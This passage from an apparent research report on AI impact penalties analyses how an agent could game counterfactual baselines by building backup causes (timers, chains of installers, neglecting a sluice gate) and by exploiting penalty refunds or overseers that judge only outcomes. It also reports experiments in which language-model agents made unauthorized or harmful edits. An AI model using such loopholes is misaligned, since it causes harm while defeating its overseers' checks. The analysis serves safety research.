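The designer also has to name the delicate state in advance, and the agent may find a backup that nobody named. A more general approach is to treat the penalty's own baseline as the delicate state. (This is original working.) When the agent considers setting the timer, it computes its score as if the baseline at every later step were the one that would have followed a no-op now. This covers timers, robots and tipped-off neighbors without the designer having to list them. At step 2 the agent uses the real baseline, so a vase it has rescued stays protected. But when planning, the agent counts each lasting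 change again at every later step, much as under the inaction baseline, so it may pass up useful work.

Such scores are difficult to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can identify them only for effects over a single time step. The timer always works over more than one step, so the designer would need a causal model or a simulator.

### The regress argument

Most of these rules need somebody to decide which backups the agent made. There is an argument that no counterfactual penalty can do this without going in a circle:

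- An impact penalty is supposed to define which changes the agent is responsible for, by comparing the world with a baseline.
- If the baseline contains a backup that the agent made, the penalty misses the harm that the backup covers, so the baseline has to leave that backup out.
- Leaving it out requires a way to tell the agent's own backups from those it found.
- A backup is the agent's own if the agent caused it to exist.
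- Whether the agent caused something to exist is the kind of question that the penalty was supposed to answer.

The agent can exploit this circle. Suppose it first starts an installer, a device that will set the timer at step 1 if nobody else has, and then sets the timer itself. The timer would have been set anyway, so a "but for" test classifies it as a found backup. If the designer also tests the installer, the agent can first arrange for a second installer that would start the first one, and so on.

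Talking about causes instead of comparisons doesn't remove the circularity. *Counterfactual harm* points out that the formal methods for identifying causes are built on counterfactuals, so a definition that says one thing "causes" another still depends on a comparison but leaves it unstated. To apply Halpern's definition, for example, we still work out what would happen without an act, though we hold some facts fixed.

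The argument defeats rules that test the agent's acts one at a time, but not a rule that removes the agent's whole history. The agent takes a finite number of steps, so any chain of installers begins with an act that none of the agent's own devices backs up. Removing that history therefore removes the chain, with no need to classify its links. The comparison is still counterfactual, but it is not circular, because "everything the agent did" is a list of actions, not a judgment about their effects. As with the inaction baseline, the designer needs a starting point for that list that stays the same when the agent restarts.

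Another reply is to keep a log that marks every process the agent starts and every process that a marked process starts, so that the installer passes its mark on to the timer. The penalty would then remove marked processes from the baseline. Marking uses only facts about what happened, so the penalty doesn't have to predict another world until the marking is complete. But if the agent speaks to a neighbor, the log has to mark either everything he does afterwards or nothing. If it marks everything, most of what happens around the pond may soon carry a mark.

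A log also misses backups that the agent creates by doing nothing. Suppose the agent's job includes greasing a sluice gate. It stops, knowing that the gate will then give way on day 40 and drain the pond, and pumps the pond dry on day 39. The log contains no command that made the gate fail. Comparing the outcome with a world of no-ops also fails if nobody else would have greased the gate, because the gate gives way there too. A default policy that includes the greasing catches the harm, because the pond would still be full under that policy.

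Full inaction rollouts penalize the agent when it creates the backup, so nobody has to decide later whether the backup counts as the agent's own doing. The agent receives a penalty of 100 when it starts the installer, provided the forecast extends to the point where the pond is empty.

Criminal law has a version of this problem when defendants create the conditions of their own defense. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) describes a man who sets a forest fire that threatens a town so that he will be justified in burning his enemy's farm as a firebreak. According to *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017), the law mostly denies such people the defense, while most theorists would grant it and punish them for contriving it. Denying the defense is like penalizing the agent for pumping, and punishing the contrivance is like penalizing it for the timer. Robinson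 would grant the defense because, once the fire is burning, society wants anyone, including the man who set it, to make the firebreak and save the town. He would instead hold the man liable for setting the fire with the intention of getting the farm burned. *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (Alexander, 2012) likewise holds that a person can be culpable at the time of the earlier act and innocent at the time of the later one. Robinson also criticizes laws that withdraw the defense after any causal contribution, since a man whose choice of house paint provoked a neighbor to attack him could lose the right to defend himself. A log that marks everything the agent has influenced would have the same fault. Robinson's rule avoids it by considering what the person intended or knowingly risked when he created the conditions, whereas a penalty based on a forecast depends only on the predicted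 damage.

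## What experiments and real incentive schemes show

No published experiment seems to have let an agent both earn reward by doing harm and build a backup cause to escape the penalty. Researchers have tested impact penalties against other failures, first in grid worlds and more recently with language models. The clearest evidence that anyone manipulates a baseline for gain comes from companies.

### Grid worlds from 2018 to 2020

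Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent in four small worlds. Three were the sushi restaurant, the vase on the conveyor belt and the off-switch. In the fourth, a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The agent practiced for 10,000 episodes with each penalty, making fewer random moves over time, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

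In the box world, the results depended more on the deviation measure than on the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility kept the box out of the corner with all three baselines. A penalty based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state failed to do so with any of them, because both routes make that state unreachable and so get the same maximum penalty. In the other worlds, the results differed between baselines.

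| Baseline | Failure observed |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference: the agent takes the sushi off the belt |
| Inaction | Offsetting: the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Measures that count only losses also let it disable its off-switch |
| Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Missed delayed effects: the agent disables its off-switch, in the tests by Turner and colleagues |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | None in the sushi, vase and box worlds |

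None of these worlds lets an agent build a useful backup. The conveyor belt comes closest, since a vase the agent puts on it will break some steps later. But the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, not for breaking it, so it has no harmful act to hide from the penalty. A test of the loophole needs a harmful act that earns reward and a device that would do the same harm later.

Such a world would be easy to build, since the pond fits into a few squares. An agent that tries random moves for thousands of episodes would probably set the timer and then pump by chance. The lack of an observed case is therefore weak evidence about whether simple agents could learn the trick.

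The researchers' method for choosing the penalty weight would also have hidden the problem. For each penalty and world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. At a pond without a timer, this search wouldn't favor a weight of 30, which makes the timer pointless, over one of 0.3, which doesn't.

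*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested agents in larger worlds, where patterns of living cells can change on their own. In some tasks, yellow patterns appeared at random. A simple side-effect penalty made agents less safe toward these patterns, because destroying a new one brought the world closer to its initial state. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant. The penalty also almost always lowered performance on the task.

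*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. It scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the world had evolved without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

This scoring method would expose an engineered backup, since the comparison world contains nothing the agent built. An agent that used the trick would get a low penalty but a bad score. SafeLife might let an agent build a timer, since a cell it creates could disturb a pattern several steps later. But the task reward ignored the green cells, so the agent had nothing to gain by destroying them on purpose.

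### A one-step penalty with a safe default

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary goals with "overseers", which can be anything that assigns a number to an action, such as a weaker language model. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

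where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0(s)$ is a default action that the designer regards as safe. The agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is.

The weight $\lambda_t$ changes as the agent works:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm that the operator will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight adjusts. The weight rises after a harmful step and falls gradually after harmless ones, so nobody has to find the right value in advance.

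Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over $n$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks, but it can be loose early on. If $\lambda_0$ is 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\bar\lambda$ is 0.8, a target of 5 percent guarantees only 14 percent over the first 100 steps.

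They tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each choice was, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default in each state was the choice with the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

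| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed near or below the targets. In the first game the agent lost no reward at the 15 percent target, but in the second it lost about a fifth of its reward even at that target.

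Another test compared the adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a grid world where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. Violation rates were about 23 percent with both, but the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed weight made the agent wait for up to 33 steps in a row in winter, when there was little to harm.

The proof assumes that the default action causes no harm in any state, and an engineered backup breaks this assumption. Once the sluice is due to open late in step 2, doing nothing at step 2 leaves the pond empty. Raising the weight then only pushes the agent toward doing nothing while the pond drains.

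The proof also assumes that every other action gets a penalty above zero. If the overseers judge actions by what happens to the pond, they give pumping and doing nothing the same score, so $\Delta$ is zero and no weight deters the agent.

The measure of harm in the games would hide this. It counts only the violations beyond those of the least harmful choice available, so the agent isn't penalized when no safe choice exists. An agent that first removed every safe choice could then empty the pond with a recorded violation rate of zero, and the mathematical guarantee would still hold.

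Overseers that judge the act rather than its outcome would do better. A language model given the description "the agent pumps the pond dry" may score it badly whether or not a timer is running, especially if the model isn't told about the timer. Overman and Bayati did not test this. They acknowledge that a safe default can be hard to find, and that a method that controls an average rate is less suited to rare catastrophes.

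The paper's own grid world may violate the assumption. The paper defines harm as the number of animals in the cell where the agent ends up, and the default is to stay put, so the default seems to count as harmful whenever there are animals in the agent's cell. The method still met its target, which suggests that it can work when the default is sometimes harmful, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

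### Agents that do each other favors

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested an explicit side-effect penalty on language-model agents that share a code repository. The two agents each had their own task and files. One needed a change to a file the other owned, and the rules told it to send such requests to a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped answering. The owner could still edit the file for the other agent without review, which the researchers call a favor.

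Nobody told the owner to help, and the two agents had no shared reward, but favors still occurred in 58.8 percent of runs across four models. On some tasks, called traps, the obvious edit broke the software of a team that had no agent present, although a safe edit was available. On these tasks, 43.7 percent of favors broke that team's software. The share was at most 1.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and as high as 75.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

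To test remedies, the researchers ran one model, GPT-6-Luna, through 20 runs of ten trap tasks for each condition. Agents earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each failing test of an absent team, and the share of favors that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The researchers also tried automatic reports of the damage, with no points at stake. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

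| Condition | Favors in 200 tasks | Harmful favors | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 155 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Report naming the files that caused the failures | 165 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Report that also names the exact item | 174 | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, but the agents also received a running record of which tasks had lost them points, from which they learned that they had done damage. These reports alone worked about as well, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself.

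Some agents responded to the penalty by making a narrower edit, such as adding a separate page-size setting for one service instead of raising the limit for everyone. Others stopped helping, in one case even though the original favor had been harmless. A blunter remedy, telling agents to make only the edits their own tasks required, eliminated favors, but agents that needed those favors could not finish their tasks.

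This penalty would have been hard to escape with a backup. It counts failing tests whatever made them fail, and the tests pass at the start of each task, so it works like a starting-state baseline, and a second cause of the same failure would not reduce the penalty. The repository also resets after every task, so a backup could not carry over to the next one.

The researchers' measure of harm is easier to get around than their penalty. They use a "but for" test, counting a favor as harmful if undoing its edits makes the absent team's tests pass again. If an edit the owner made for its own task had also broken the same test, undoing the favor would not make that test pass, and the favor would count as harmless. Nothing in the results suggests that an agent did this.

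The experiment also did not train the model on the penalty. The agents only read the scoring rule in their instructions and remembered earlier tasks. An agent trained against a penalty for thousands of episodes has far more chances to find a way around it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a check that needs no baseline. It sets 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user authorized. A program flags every change not on the list. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, with rates from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change.

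Many of these failures happened because the models guessed. When a request was ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, the models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs. On unambiguous tasks, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

A backup does not excuse an agent under this check. Forwarding the wrong email is a violation even if an automatic rule would have forwarded it a minute later. But someone has to write the list for every task, which impact penalties were meant to avoid. The check also measures permission rather than harm, so it treats a trivial unauthorized edit the same as a disastrous one.

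### Companies that raised their own baselines

Companies have had much more to gain than the agents in these tests from moving a baseline. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a firm could earn tradable credits for emitting less greenhouse gas than it otherwise would have. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, one tonne of which counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that burned HFC-23 it would otherwise have released earned 11,700 credits per tonne, worth far more than the cost of burning it.

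The baseline was the amount of waste gas the factory produced, so a factory could raise its baseline by producing more of the gas. If waste rises from 1.5 to 3 percent of output at a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, the plant has another 150 tonnes to burn and earns about 1.8 million more credits.

The rules capped the waste that could earn credits, but plants below the cap still had an incentive to produce more. *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that some plants produced less waste gas during periods when they could not claim credits for it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied a related Kyoto scheme and found that every Russian project of this type increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more could earn it credits. The study covers only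 a handful of projects and has no control group, but the timing is hard to explain without the credits.

The operator of New England's power grid paid large customers to use less power than their normal consumption, which it measured over a short initial period. Two paper mills in Maine usually generated much of their own electricity. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), they ran their generators less during the measurement period and bought more from the grid. They then went back to running their generators as usual and collected payments for the apparent reduction.

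In a 2013 settlement, Rumford Paper agreed to pay a \$10 million penalty and return about \$2.8 million. The same year, FERC ordered Lincoln Paper and Tissue to pay \$5 million and return about \$379,000, and the company contested the order in court. A regulator noticed both cases, so they can't show how common the practice was.

The firms' incentive has the same form as the pond agent's. Let $B$ be the damage in the baseline and $A$ the actual damage. The agent's penalty is $A - B$ and the firms received $B - A$, so both gain by raising $B$. Both raise $B$ through their own earlier conduct, and neither rule depends on why $B$ is high. The mills' behavior during the measurement period corresponds to the agent setting its timer.

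The analogy between these firms and the pond agent fails after the baseline is raised. The firms wanted credit for a reduction and had no harm to hide. The mills went back to their usual power purchases, and the plants burned gas that they would not otherwise have made, so other people paid for reductions that were not real. The pond agent raises the baseline and then does the damage, so that $A$ is as high as $B$. The cases are good evidence that people will manipulate a counterfactual for money, but weaker evidence that anyone would arrange a second cause of a harm to avoid a penalty for causing it.

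The match is much closer if the penalty gives refunds, as it must for an agent to get its 100 back by cancelling a timer. Suppose, in an example worked out for this report, that the inaction rollouts look only two steps ahead. The agent sets the sluice to open in five steps and is penalized only 1, for the timer, because the forecast ends before the pond empties. Just before the sluice opens, the agent cancels the timer. The pond is now full in the actual world and empty in the comparison world, so the agent receives 100. It has gained 99 without touching the water, and it can set the timer again.
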